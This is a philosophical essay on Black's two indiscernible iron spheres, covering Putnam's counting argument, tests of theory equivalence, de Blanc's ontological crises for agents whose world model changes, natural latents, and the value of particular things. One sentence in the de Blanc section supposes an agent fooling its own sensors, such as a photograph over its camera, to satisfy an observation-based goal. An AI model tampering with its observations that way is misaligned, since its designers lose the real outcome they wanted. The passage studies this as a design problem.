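Holder (2022) argues that Poincaré's position in parts of *The Value of Science* is incompatible with his position in the earlier *Science and Hypothesis*, and that in the later book even the existence of the external world is merely a convention. If so, the later Poincaré could hardly have treated the number of iron spheres as a fact independent of convention.

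### Three objects or seven

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued directly that the number of objects depends on how we choose to speak. Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, sets out the argument. Putnam imagines a world with three individuals, a, b and c. Someone who counts only individuals, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap might, finds three objects. Some Polish logicians held that any two things have a *sum*, a further object made up of both. Someone who agrees with them finds seven objects:

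a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

Putnam thinks both answers are right. The choice between the two ways of counting is a convention, but someone who has adopted the first way has to say "three", because in that sense of "object" there are three. He thinks it makes no sense to ask what the facts are independently of any such choice. He objects to the comparison a realist might make between the world and dough that people can cut up in different ways. He asks what the parts of the dough are, and argues that anyone who answers by listing all seven has already sided with the Polish logician.

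Raatikainen objects that Putnam has confused a language with a theory. The Polish logician needs a word for "part of", but someone can use that word and still deny that a and b have a sum. To get seven objects, the logician must add a postulate that sums exist. People who use the same words can disagree about this postulate, so Raatikainen treats it as a claim about the world, not a choice of language. The same objection applies to K and L, who both understand "There are two spheres", although only K accepts it.

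People can use the same words with different meanings, however. A British and an American speaker may agree about a building but disagree in words about whether an office is on the first floor, because the American calls the ground floor the first. Translation shows that they don't really disagree. Putnam can say that "object" and "exist" vary in a similar way. Someone who counts three objects can translate "There is an object that is partly red and partly black" as "Something is red and something is black", at least if each individual has only one colour.

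K and L cannot translate so easily. The three individuals determine all seven of the Polish logician's objects, but L's description does not determine K's, because a six-mile line with three equally spaced spheres would match L's line just as well as K's does, and so would an eight-mile line with four. If K's universe is really L's under another description, then so is each of these longer lines. There would then be no fact about whether there are two spheres, three or twenty, as long as the space is large enough to fit them.

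In a 1984 review of Hacking's book *Representing and Intervening* for the London Review of Books, Putnam discussed a version of Einstein's theory of gravity, due to the physicist Steven Weinberg, that has no curved space-time. Putnam was willing to treat this version and the standard one as differing only in notation, provided that a full translation between them could be established. He asked why we should not "say that both versions are correct, if either is".

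According to the review, Hacking had by then taken the other side. He thought that simple assertions such as "My typewriter is on the desk" are definitely true or false, while physical theories are only more or less instructive representations. Putnam insisted that no interesting class of statements is free of our own conceptual contribution, and complained that Hacking wanted truth to be "totally non-perspectival". "There is one sphere here" looks more like the remark about the typewriter than like a physical theory, so the later Hacking might have found it harder to treat the number of spheres as a choice of description. The 1975 paper, however, concerned universes in which nobody is present to make such remarks.

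Putnam later gave up the theory of truth he held in 1984. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he returned to realism but still denied that there is a uniquely correct representation of objects and their properties. So his argument about counting does not depend on the earlier theory.

### Translating between one sphere and two

Logicians have precise tests for whether two theories differ only in wording. The simplest is *definitional equivalence*, which holds when the terms of each theory can be defined in the other and, with these definitions added, both theories have the same consequences. For example, a theory of order that uses "<" can define "x ≤ y" as "x < y or x = y", and one that uses "≤" can define "x < y" as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y".

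A definition of this kind adds a word to a theory without adding or removing any objects. Definitionally equivalent theories therefore describe collections of the same size, and a theory of exactly two things cannot be equivalent to a theory of exactly one.

This test may be too strict. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, point out that one can formulate Euclidean geometry with points alone, with lines alone or with both. These theories seem to say the same thing, but they fail the test because they use different *sorts* of object. Barrett and Halvorson's weaker test, *Morita equivalence*, allows a theory to define new sorts from old ones in four ways:

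- by forming ordered pairs of existing things
- by putting two sorts together, with a separate copy of each member
- by selecting the things that meet some condition
- by treating related things as one

Two theories are Morita equivalent if repeated definitions of these kinds can turn both into the same theory. *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity* (2017) shows that geometries of points and geometries of lines are, in a precise sense, equally correct, but argues that this does not undermine realism. A realist can accept that the same space can be described well in several ways.

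The simplest version of the disagreement between K and L uses only one relation, J(x, y), which holds when a straight two-mile journey leads from x to y.

| | K's theory | L's theory |
|---|---|---|
| How many things there are | exactly two | exactly one |
| Where J holds | from each thing to the other, and from neither to itself | from the thing to itself |
| Rearrangements that preserve J | leaving both in place, and the swap | leaving the thing in place |

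Morita equivalence allows the number of objects to differ, so a difference in number alone doesn't rule out L's theory. L can define two things by taking two copies of the single sphere, but the definition has to include one rule that leads from the original to its first copy and another that leads to its second. "Is a first copy" is then true of only one of the copies, so exchanging them would not be a symmetry, and L therefore can't define two indiscernible spheres.

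Barrett and Halvorson prove a general theorem that turns this into a proof that the theories are not equivalent.

1. If two theories are Morita equivalent, one can pair up the situations they allow so that the structure-preserving maps match too. Barrett and Halvorson call this *categorical equivalence*.
2. In particular, paired situations must have the same number of symmetries, counting the one that leaves everything in place.
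3. K's theory allows only one kind of situation, and it has two symmetries.
4. L's theory also allows only one kind of situation, but it has one symmetry.
5. So the theories are not categorically equivalent, and therefore not Morita equivalent.

K can define L's single sphere by treating Castor and Pollux as one thing. But K's theory still contains the two original spheres and their swap, and L can't define anything that matches them.

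K's and L's theories fail this test even though categorical equivalence is easy to satisfy, which makes the failure significant. Barrett and Halvorson think categorical equivalence is too lenient, because it counts some theories as equivalent when there is good reason to think they are not. *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups* (2022) mentions another notion weaker than definitional equivalence, called *bi-interpretability*. K's and L's theories are not bi-interpretable either, because bi-interpretability also preserves symmetries.

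The example leaves out almost everything about the two spaces, and *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* notes that it is still unclear how to apply tests such as Morita equivalence to theories that nobody has formulated in elementary logic. But the difference would remain even if we added the rest of space, because sliding everything two miles along K's line swaps the spheres, while on L's line it returns every place to where it started.

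### Why L may reject the test

If Morita equivalence is the right measure of translation, K's and L's descriptions do not meet the condition Putnam set in 1984. This counts against the claim that K and L differ only in their words, but it does not show that the number of spheres is a fact. K's theory might have more structure than the universe does, as Leibniz thought Clarke's absolute space did, so it is still possible that only L's description is true.

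L can reply that the test assumes what is in dispute, because it represents K's universe by a collection with two members and treats swapping them as different from leaving them in place. The members of a mathematical collection are distinct because somebody has stipulated it. L thinks that K's collection is just one way of representing a universe, so a symmetry of the collection need not correspond to anything in the universe.

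K doesn't have to claim that swapping the spheres would produce a different universe, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Leibniz once argued against indiscernible things by supposing that God could have exchanged their positions. This supposition fails for two atoms alone in relational space, where an exchange would change nothing. K can accept that and still call the universe symmetrical, just as a face can be symmetrical without a second face that has its halves exchanged.

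K and L disagree about more than the number of spheres. The sentence "From some sphere, a straight journey of two miles leads back to that same sphere" is true on L's theory and false on K's, although it neither names a sphere nor gives the number of spheres. L must therefore leave it off the list of general truths that the two descriptions are supposed to share. L can justify this by saying that "that same sphere" is a claim about identity, which is what K and L cannot agree on.

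The remaining items on the list are all the things a traveller could report step by step without claiming to have returned to the same sphere. A journey from a sphere leads to a sphere, another journey from there leads to a sphere, and so on. Computer scientists have a precise test for this kind of agreement. Two systems are *bisimilar* if their states can be paired so that every step in one has a matching step in the other, and matching steps always lead to paired states. K's and L's theories pass this test because both of K's spheres pair with L's one, and every journey leads from a sphere to a sphere.

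L can therefore give an exact meaning to the claim that there is no difference, but only by choosing a test that ignores identity. K can object that a description of a universe should do more than record what a traveller would meet next. The lines with three, four or twenty spheres are also all bisimilar to K's, so L has to treat every one of these numbers as a matter of description.

That might seem to leave no spheres, only ways of talking about them. Murphy raises a similar worry about the view that facts about particular things are never fully determinate. Murphy thinks that view is not credible unless one gives up the assumption that material things determinately exist and are distinct whenever they are separated in space. L can keep more of this assumption than Murphy's opponents can. L can say that there is definitely iron on the closed line and definitely at least one sphere, and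 that separated spheres would definitely be two. L denies only that there is a fact about whether the sphere two miles away is separated from this one.

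## Carrying a goal about "this sphere" from one count to the other

The number of spheres can matter in practice to anyone with plans for them. Suppose an agent, either a person or a machine, stands on a sphere and wants to polish "this sphere". It first believes K's description, with two spheres on a closed line four miles long. It then comes to prefer L's, with one sphere on a line two miles long, and has to work out what its goal now requires. In de Blanc's terms, this is an *ontological crisis*, because the agent has replaced the model of the world that was used to define its goal.

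The other sphere has an exact twin of the agent on it, as in Adams's example of the two globes, so that the spheres remain indiscernible. Each twin uses "this sphere" to mean the one it is standing on.

### Four goals

Each sphere is either polished (P) or not (N), so the four possible states are PP, PN, NP and NN. The first letter stands for the sphere the agent is standing on and the second for the other sphere. The table gives four goals the agent might have and the value each assigns to each state.

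| Goal | PP | PN | NP | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sphere is polished | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some sphere is polished | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All spheres are polished | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The number of polished spheres | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In PN and NP the spheres are discernible, since only one is polished. Exact twins who obey deterministic laws will polish their spheres at the same moment, so their universe goes straight from NN to PP. It can reach PN or NP only if something happens by chance, for instance if each twin tosses a coin and polishes its sphere on heads.

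The twins agree on the value of every state under three of the goals, but not under "this sphere is polished". Under that goal, the agent prefers PN to NP, while its twin, whose goal is worded identically, prefers NP to PN. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". Their preferences sound identical but differ because "my" refers to a different country for each.

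### Dropping the names

A purely qualitative description of the universe can include the fact that one sphere is polished and the other is not, but it can't specify which, so PN and NP both fit it. If the agent drops the names of the spheres, including "this sphere", these two states merge, leaving three: both polished, one polished and neither polished.

A goal survives the merger only if it gives PN and NP the same value. More generally, if U is the value that a goal gives to each state, the goal has to meet this *invariance condition*:

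U(g(s)) = U(s) for every state s and every symmetry g

The only symmetry to check is the swap, which exchanges PN with NP and leaves PP and NN unchanged. "Some sphere" and "the number of polished spheres" each assign 1 to both PN and NP, and "all spheres" assigns 0 to both. "This sphere" fails the check because it assigns 1 to PN and 0 to NP, so no single value for the merged state can match both.

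Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, use the same condition because an agent learns faster if it can treat matching situations as one. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a symmetry of a decision problem as a rearrangement of states and actions that preserves the available moves, the chance of each outcome and the reward. Given such a symmetry, the agent can solve the smaller, merged problem, and the best policy there is also a best policy for the original.

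*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) gives a small example, a two-by-two grid with one reward. A reflection swaps two of the squares, and also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", so those two squares can be merged, reducing the four states to three. If the agent earned its reward for standing in only one of the swapped squares, the reflection would no longer preserve the reward and the merger would fail, as it does for a goal about "this sphere".

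Mazouz and colleagues calculate the number of merged states by dividing the number of original states by the size of each matching group. This works only if all the groups are the same size. Here the groups are {PP}, {NN} and {PN, NP}, so the four states merge into three, but dividing by two would give two.

Their states also record where the agent is, which shows why the twin matters. A lone agent on one of two spheres has eight possible states, because there are four ways of polishing Castor and Pollux and two places to stand. The swap moves the agent along with the polish, so "only Castor is polished, and the agent is on Castor" matches "only Pollux is polished, and the agent is on Pollux". The agent stands on polished iron in both states, so the two can merge without loss to its goal. The eight states become four, and "this sphere" survives as the qualitative description "the sphere with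 the agent on it".

Once there is an exact twin, that description fits both spheres. A complete qualitative account of the universe would then include the fact that one twin stands on polished iron and the other on dull iron, but not which twin is *me*. The agent can still learn its own position in the universe by looking down. Philosophers call a universe with one position marked in it a *centred world*. "This sphere is polished" is a goal about centred worlds, whereas the other three goals concern only the universe.

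An agent can merge some states and keep others apart. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a gate that takes a value from 0 to 1 for each combination of state and action. At 0 the agent uses a model that assumes the symmetry, and at 1 it uses the true model, so it can simplify where the symmetry holds and avoid mistakes where the symmetry fails. This would not help an agent that cares about "this sphere", because the swap would merge only PN and NP, and the agent has to keep those two states apart.

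### Moving to one sphere

Changing from K's description to L's is a different operation. L's universe has only two states, because its one sphere is either polished or unpolished. Folding K's line turns PP into P and NN into N. PN and NP have no counterpart in L's description, because the merged places would have to be both polished and unpolished.

| Goal | K's PP | K's NN | L's P | L's N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
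| This sphere is polished | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Some sphere is polished | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All spheres are polished | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The number of polished spheres | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four goals rank a polished universe above an unpolished one on either description. "This sphere" therefore survives the move to one sphere. It did not survive the loss of the names because it treats PN and NP differently, but L's universe contains neither.

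Only "the number of polished spheres" changes, by a factor of two. This factor makes no difference as long as the agent is choosing between ways of polishing this universe. If one method has a 30 per cent chance of success and another has a 60 per cent chance, their expected values are 0.6 and 1.2 for K, and 0.3 and 0.6 for L, so both choose the second method.

### Going back to two

The opposite change, from one sphere to two, leaves more of the new goal undetermined. Suppose the agent began with L's description and the goal "the sphere is polished", which gives P a value of 1 and N a value of 0. It then adopts K's description. It can give PP a value of 1 and NN a value of 0, but its old goal gave no values to PN and NP because its old model had no such states. The new goal could be "this sphere is polished", "some sphere is polished" or "all spheres are polished", or it could give half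 credit for one polished sphere. Any pair of values for PN and NP is compatible with what the agent wanted before.

Observation can't settle which version of the goal the agent should have. K's and L's models predict the same observations only while the two spheres match, and during that time all these versions of the goal give the same values. If the agent walked two miles from a polished sphere and found a dull one, it would learn that there were two spheres, but not which version of the goal it should now have.

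The versions lead to different actions once the spheres can differ. Suppose each twin will toss a fair coin and polish its sphere on heads. The coins can be linked, so that they always land the same way up, or independent. An agent that believes in one sphere sees no difference between these options, because it thinks there is only one coin and the sphere has an even chance of being polished either way. For an agent that believes in two spheres, the expected values are as follows.

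| Goal | Linked coins | Ordinary coins |
|---|---|---|
| This sphere is polished | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some sphere is polished | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All spheres are polished | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The number of polished spheres | 1 | 1 |

An agent whose goal has become "some sphere is polished" should choose ordinary coins, and one whose goal has become "all spheres are polished" should choose linked coins. Both goals agree with "the sphere is polished" in every situation the agent previously thought possible.

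### When the count changes a choice

The factor of two begins to matter when the agent compares the symmetric universe with one whose number of spheres nobody disputes. Suppose the agent has a 0.4 chance of living in the symmetric iron universe and a 0.6 chance of living in a recognisably different universe, which K and L agree contains one copper sphere. The agent must choose between two bets. One yields a polished universe if the universe is iron, and the other does so if it is copper. An agent who wants as many polished spheres as possible calculates these expected values.

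| | Bet on the iron universe | Bet on the copper universe |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two iron spheres | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Counting one iron sphere | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

K should bet on iron and L on copper, although they expect the same observations, accept the same probabilities and describe their goal in the same words. Under the other three goals, the figures are 0.4 for iron and 0.6 for copper on either count, so an agent with any of them should bet on copper and need not settle how many iron spheres there are.

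Whether K and L disagree also depends on p, the chance of the iron universe. K bets on iron when 2p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is more than one third. L does so only when p is more than one half. Their different counts therefore lead to different bets only when p is between one third and one half.

The 0.4 has to be the probability that an outsider would give. Under what Armstrong calls the *self-indication assumption*, an agent should reason as if it had been picked at random from all the observers it might be, which favours universes with more observers. Since K thinks the iron universe contains two agents, K would raise the probability of that universe from 0.4 to about 0.57. If K then also counted two polished spheres, K would be counting the twin twice. Armstrong avoids this by using only the outsider's probabilities and what the agents want.

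In one of Armstrong's examples, a fair coin determines how many copies of an agent there will be: one if it lands heads, and two, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Because the copies are exactly alike, they will all make the same decision. If they care about their total gain and the price is £x, the expected gain is:

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

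They should therefore buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. Copies who care about their average gain should pay no more than 50 pence, just as averaging over the two spheres would reduce K's 0.8 to 0.4. Armstrong's agents disagree about how to combine the gains, though they agree that tails produces two copies, whereas K and L agree that they should add up the polished spheres and disagree about how many there are.

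*Against Self-Location* (2024) makes a similar point with five copies of one person, each of whom bets on a number she was assigned. If they want the greatest total winnings, they should all bet as though each copy had an equal chance of being any of the five. But the goal could weight some copies' winnings more than others', and the paper asks why equal weighting should be the only plausible option.

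A factor of two can also matter within a single universe if the agent has more than one goal. Armstrong notes that one kind of selfish agent assigns exactly half the expected value that a fully altruistic agent assigns to the same coupon. The two agents make the same choices unless their preferences are mixed with others. In the iron universe, suppose the agent values each polished sphere at 1 and the delay from polishing at −1.5. K should polish, because 2 − 1.5 is positive, but L should not, because 1 − 1.5 is negative. The twins work at the same time, so a second sphere doesn't double the delay. If the agent instead disliked effort and counted the effort of both twins, K would double the negative value of the effort along with the positive value of the polishing, and would agree with L again.

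### De Blanc's method

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own observations. The goal "I see polished iron below me" means the same whether there are two spheres or one. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about what it changes in the world. The agent's observations are only a proxy for that, and it might manipulate them, for example by sticking a photograph of polished iron over its camera.

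De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states.

1. For each model, write down the chance of moving from any state to any other after each action, and the chance of each observation in each state.
2. Look for a map, φ, from the new model's states to the old model's. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with a probability of 0.7 and to another with a probability of 0.3. Look for a second map in the opposite direction as well.
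3. Test the maps by prediction. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as taking the action directly. Translated states should also predict the same observations.
4. Adjust both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible. De Blanc measures it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other.
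5. Give each new state the expected value of the old states that it corresponds to. In symbols, the new goal is U∘φ, which means applying φ and then the old goal U.

The third step adapts bisimulation, the test that K's and L's theories passed, to models that match only approximately.

De Blanc tried the method on the corridor that turns out to have five locations instead of four. The agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end. A program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. The runs ended at several different maps. The best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding end, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. Its map divided the new middle location, which had no natural counterpart, almost equally between the two old middle locations, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. This did no harm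 because neither of those locations had any value. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the new middle location would have been worth about half as much as the second.

The simplest case for the spheres is when the twins always match. K's model then has the states PP and NN, and L's has P and N. Polishing leads to the polished state in both models, and the observations are the same. De Blanc requires that the states' labels make no difference, and that a map between two models with the same structure preserve that structure exactly. So P corresponds to PP and N to NN.

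The tables of probabilities don't include the number of spheres, which affects only the values the agent gives to the states. An agent that wants as many polished spheres as possible and moves from K's model to L's will therefore give P a value of 2, even though it now believes there is only one sphere, and will still bet on iron. One that moves from L's model to K's will give PP a value of 1 and will still bet on copper. De Blanc's method keeps an agent's choices stable when its model changes, but those choices depend on which model its designers used when they wrote the goal.

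### Where ties arise

Moving from L's model to all four of K's states is harder. Suppose the agent can polish, tarnish or wait. To keep the example small, suppose also that the twin always takes the same action, even when the spheres differ. Polishing then leads to PP from any state, tarnishing leads to NN, and waiting changes nothing.

If the agent can see the iron under its feet, PN looks like P to it and NP looks like N. The best map follows these observations, so "the sphere is polished" becomes "this sphere is polished". If the agent's only sensor is instead a telescope pointed two miles ahead, it sees dull iron in PN, so PN corresponds to N and the same goal becomes "the other sphere is polished". The method chooses between the possible extensions of the goal only because of where the agent's sensor points. If the agent has both sensors, in PN it sees polished iron below and dull iron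 ahead, which L's model treats as impossible. The mismatch is then infinite for every map, and the method gives no answer.

For an agent that can't see the polish at all, PN and NP behave alike, since polishing leads from either to PP and tarnishing leads from either to NN. Two maps therefore tie exactly for best by de Blanc's measure.

| K's state | One best map | The other best map |
|---|---|---|
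| PP | P | P |
| PN | P | N |
| NP | N | P |
| NN | N | N |

The swap turns each of these maps into the other. With natural logarithms, each has a total mismatch of 5.41. Maps that treat PN and NP alike do worse. Sending both to P gives 5.57, and dividing each equally between P and N gives 6.96. A program that starts from a random map could therefore end with either of the best two, and the agent's goal would become "this sphere" or "the other sphere" by chance. De Blanc wanted the labels to make no difference, but each of the best maps treats PN and NP differently, even though only the labels distinguish PN from NP.

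Even an agent that can see its own sphere has a problem if its old model was K's and included all four states. Minimising the mismatch makes L's P correspond to PP with probability 5/6 and to PN with probability 1/6. L's N corresponds to NN with probability 5/6 and to NP with probability 1/6. P still has a higher value than N under all four goals, but under "some sphere is polished" N now has a value of 1/6, although no sphere is polished. The fractions depend on how many actions the model lists. If the agent had a second polishing tool that did exactly the same job, the 5/6 for PP would rise to 9/10. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones.

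### What two models are sure to share

De Blanc's method looks for the best available translation between two models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents can be certain that a translation exists. Their agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different *latent* variables, which are variables that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

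- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural. Anyone can estimate it from a small region, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the motions in one region from the detailed motions in another some distance away.

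Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then be sure of working out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is natural. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, it is part of the information they share, and Bob's variable must contain all of that information. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since either satisfies mediation, so Alice can be sure of recovering hers only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

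This bears on de Blanc's agent, which aims to keep a region at a certain temperature and whose model of physics changes from classical to quantum. De Blanc worries that the goal depends on the movement of atoms, which are not basic objects in the new model. Since temperature is approximately natural, the new model should still contain it in some form, provided the model predicts the same measurements and explains how they are related.

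For K and L, let X₁ be what the agent sees under its feet and X₂ what it sees after walking two miles. As long as the spheres match, "polished or not" is a natural latent variable, because either observation reveals it and nothing else connects the two. The theorem therefore guarantees that K and L can translate "both spheres are polished" into "the sphere is polished" and back. It doesn't guarantee a translation for the number of spheres, because that number is always two in K's model and always one in L's, and a quantity that never varies within a model carries no information.

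"This sphere" can fail to translate even between two agents who accept the same count. Suppose the twins both believe K's description and toss ordinary coins. Let X₁ be the state of the agent's sphere and X₂ the state of its twin's. They agree that PP, PN, NP and NN each have probability one quarter. If the agent uses X₁ as its latent variable and the twin uses X₂, both variables satisfy mediation, but neither twin can work out the other's variable from its own. Wentworth and Lorell use the same pair of choices to prove that Alice's variable must be natural.

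Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem in systems that generate images. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) notes that two systems can produce exactly the same range of outputs but represent them differently inside, so that only one has separate variables for colour and size. It proposes requiring a single model to also fit data from several altered environments. Polishing only one of the spheres would be a useful alteration, but K's and L's models would then no longer predict the same observations.

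*Elementary Condensation* describes a related theory that Eisenstat published in 2025. The theory holds that there is roughly a right answer to which concepts a set of data contains, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. K and L have the same data, so a result of this kind could imply that they share the concept of polish without implying that they agree on how many spheres there are.

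Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for small errors in the two conditions. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches usually have the same majority, and someone who knows only one batch lacks, on average, 0.058 bits of information about the majority in the other. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's bias would lack at most about 0.12 bits.

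Small differences between the agents' predictions are more dangerous. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample, adapted here to spheres. Suppose each sphere is engraved with a pattern of a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the patterns match, as they would if there were only one sphere, and another is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a tiny probability, so that about 50 bits of evidence would change its mind, as much as from seeing a fair coin land heads 50 times in a row. The first agent's natural latent variable contains all million bits of the pattern, while the second agent's contains nothing. The post concedes that predictions 50 bits apart may not be close in any useful sense. It also constructs a latent variable that is less sensitive to such differences, although the guarantee weakens as the number of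 observations grows.

Even a perfect translation of this kind carries over information but not value. Two natural latent variables for the same observations determine each other, but their numbers can differ, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. K may give "polished" a value of 2 where L gives it 1, and under the theorem they still have the same variable. The agent can therefore know exactly what "polished" means in both models and still not know whether to bet on iron or copper.

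## Whether it should matter which sphere, or how many

An agent that understands both models perfectly still has to decide what it values, and it can't settle that by making predictions. It may care about one sphere more than its exact double, or think that either would do. It may think a second polished sphere is worth as much as the first, or that it adds nothing.

### Leibniz's two cubes

Leibniz thought that nothing good could depend on which of two exactly similar things was which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument from his letters to Clarke in terms of value:

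1. Suppose that God made two objects with the same intrinsic qualities.
2. God could have put each in the other's place and left everything else alone.
3. The world would then have been neither better nor worse.
4. So God had no reason to place them one way instead of the other.
5. God never acts without a reason, so God made no such objects.

In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper*, Leibniz answers Clarke's objection about two perfectly similar cubes. Clarke thought that God might have good reasons to make both, and would then have to put them somewhere. Leibniz replied that only limited beings decide on a thing first and then wonder where to put it. God makes a single decree for the whole universe, so God cannot have a sufficient reason to make the cubes without also having one for their places. In his fourth paper, Leibniz had already accepted a consequence of this view, that if two things cannot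 exist together and neither is better than the other, God will make neither.

This would be a bad rule for anyone else. A thirsty person with two identical cups of tea has a good reason to drink one, but no reason to prefer the left-hand cup, and would be silly to drink neither. Leibniz held that some inclination always leads the mind to one option over the other. Even if he was right, the inclination need not reflect any difference in value between the cups.

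Step 3, the part of the argument that bears on the agent's goal, applies the invariance condition to the value of the world, so that exchanging two exactly similar things makes no difference to it. Someone can accept this and still believe there are two things. Leibniz granted in the fifth paper that two indiscernible things "would be Two" if they existed, and denied only that God's wisdom would allow them. Adams notes, following Clarke, that some of Leibniz's other arguments require the stronger claim that such things are impossible.

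Someone who loves one of the cubes can also accept step 3, because both cubes survive the exchange. They would disagree with Leibniz if one cube had to be destroyed, because they would have a reason to spare the one they love, while Leibniz's God would have no reason to prefer either.

### Valuing a particular thing

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen says people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for how much value it contains. A review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls these two ways of valuing particular value and personal value, and notes that the bias is not absolute.

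If Castor has particular value, Pollux has it to the same degree. Particular value therefore gives nobody a reason to save Castor instead of Pollux, although it does give a reason not to destroy either sphere and make a replacement. An agent standing on Castor needs personal value to justify putting Castor first.

Critics have tried to explain Cohen's examples without either kind of value. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of them by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, traces the value of things such as the Mona Lisa to good-making properties that nothing else could have again. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's own cases do not favour his view, but that a further case, Mirrored Histories,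 does for anyone who shares his attitude.

Black's spheres have exactly matching histories, so neither is more valuable than the other on a qualitative account of historical significance. If Castor had a Mona Lisa painted by Leonardo, Pollux would have one painted by Leonardo's twin. Anyone who still prefers the painting on Castor must care about which painting it is, or about their own connection with it.

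In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Christopher Grau discusses a $2.3 million project to clone a dog called Missy. The owners knew that the clone would not be Missy, but they wanted a dog as much like her as possible. Some critics thought the owners were too sentimental. Grau suggests that the owners were not sentimental enough, because a love that passes so easily to a duplicate seems to have been for qualities such as Missy's shiny coat and playfulness rather than for Missy herself.

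Grau quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held the opposing view that we only ever love qualities. Pascal argued that a man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it, and that nobody could love a soul regardless of its qualities. Grau replies by imagining that a close friend moves to a planet exactly like ours, where she will pursue the same plans with the same success, while a perfect duplicate takes over her life here. Most people would feel that they had lost something, even though the duplicate has every quality they valued.

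Pascal seems to offer a choice between loving a collection of qualities and loving a featureless something behind them. Grau, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, rejects both options, since a person *has* qualities without being either a bundle of them or a bare thing beneath them. This allows for loving one particular person but doesn't explain why anyone should, because reasons such as "I like her sense of humour" apply equally to the duplicate. Grau answers that two people who love each other have a history that nobody else can share with them, and the newly made duplicate took no part in the friendship she remembers.

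On Black's spheres, my friend's double also has a real history of friendship, but with somebody else. The two friendships are qualitatively the same and differ only in which friend grew up with *me*. Grau's account therefore depends on the kind of fact Adams had in mind when he said that people on one globe would understand "this globe is not that one".

Such a fact can matter a great deal. Russell (2013), in *Possible Worlds and the Objective World*, imagines that the universe is wiped out when you finish reading, and that the last 14 billion years then happen again in exactly the same way. Or the reset has already happened, and you are living in the second history. The qualitative story is the same in both cases. If the second history continues past the point where the first one ended, you have good reason to hope that you are in it. Leibniz could accept this, because you would be hoping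 for a better position in the universe rather than a better universe.

### If the one-sphere description is equally true

Suppose a woman and her friend live on a sphere on the closed line. According to K, the line is four miles long and an exactly similar pair live on the other sphere. One day the friend walks two miles straight along the line. According to K, her double does the same, so the two friends have changed places and the woman now lives with a stranger whose memories match her friend's. According to L, the line is only two miles long, so the friend has walked once around the universe and returned home.

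Nobody in the universe could notice the difference. If K is right, the woman has lost her friend in just the way Grau describes, and if L is right, she has lost nothing. If Hacking is right that both descriptions are equally true, there is no fact about whether she has lost her friend. She may fully understand the sentence "The person beside me is not the friend I grew up with" and be very distressed that it might be true. Although her distress shows that she cares about the difference, it isn't evidence that there is one.

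Most attachments would survive Hacking's view much better than this. If the friend never goes round the universe, K and L agree that the woman still lives with the person she grew up with. They also agree whenever only one of two spheres is destroyed, because the spheres are then discernible and L must count two. So someone who wants to save this sphere *instead of* its double has a definite goal whenever it is possible to save just one. The goal loses its meaning only when exact doubles trade places or when someone asks which is which while everything still matches.

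### Whether an exact copy adds anything

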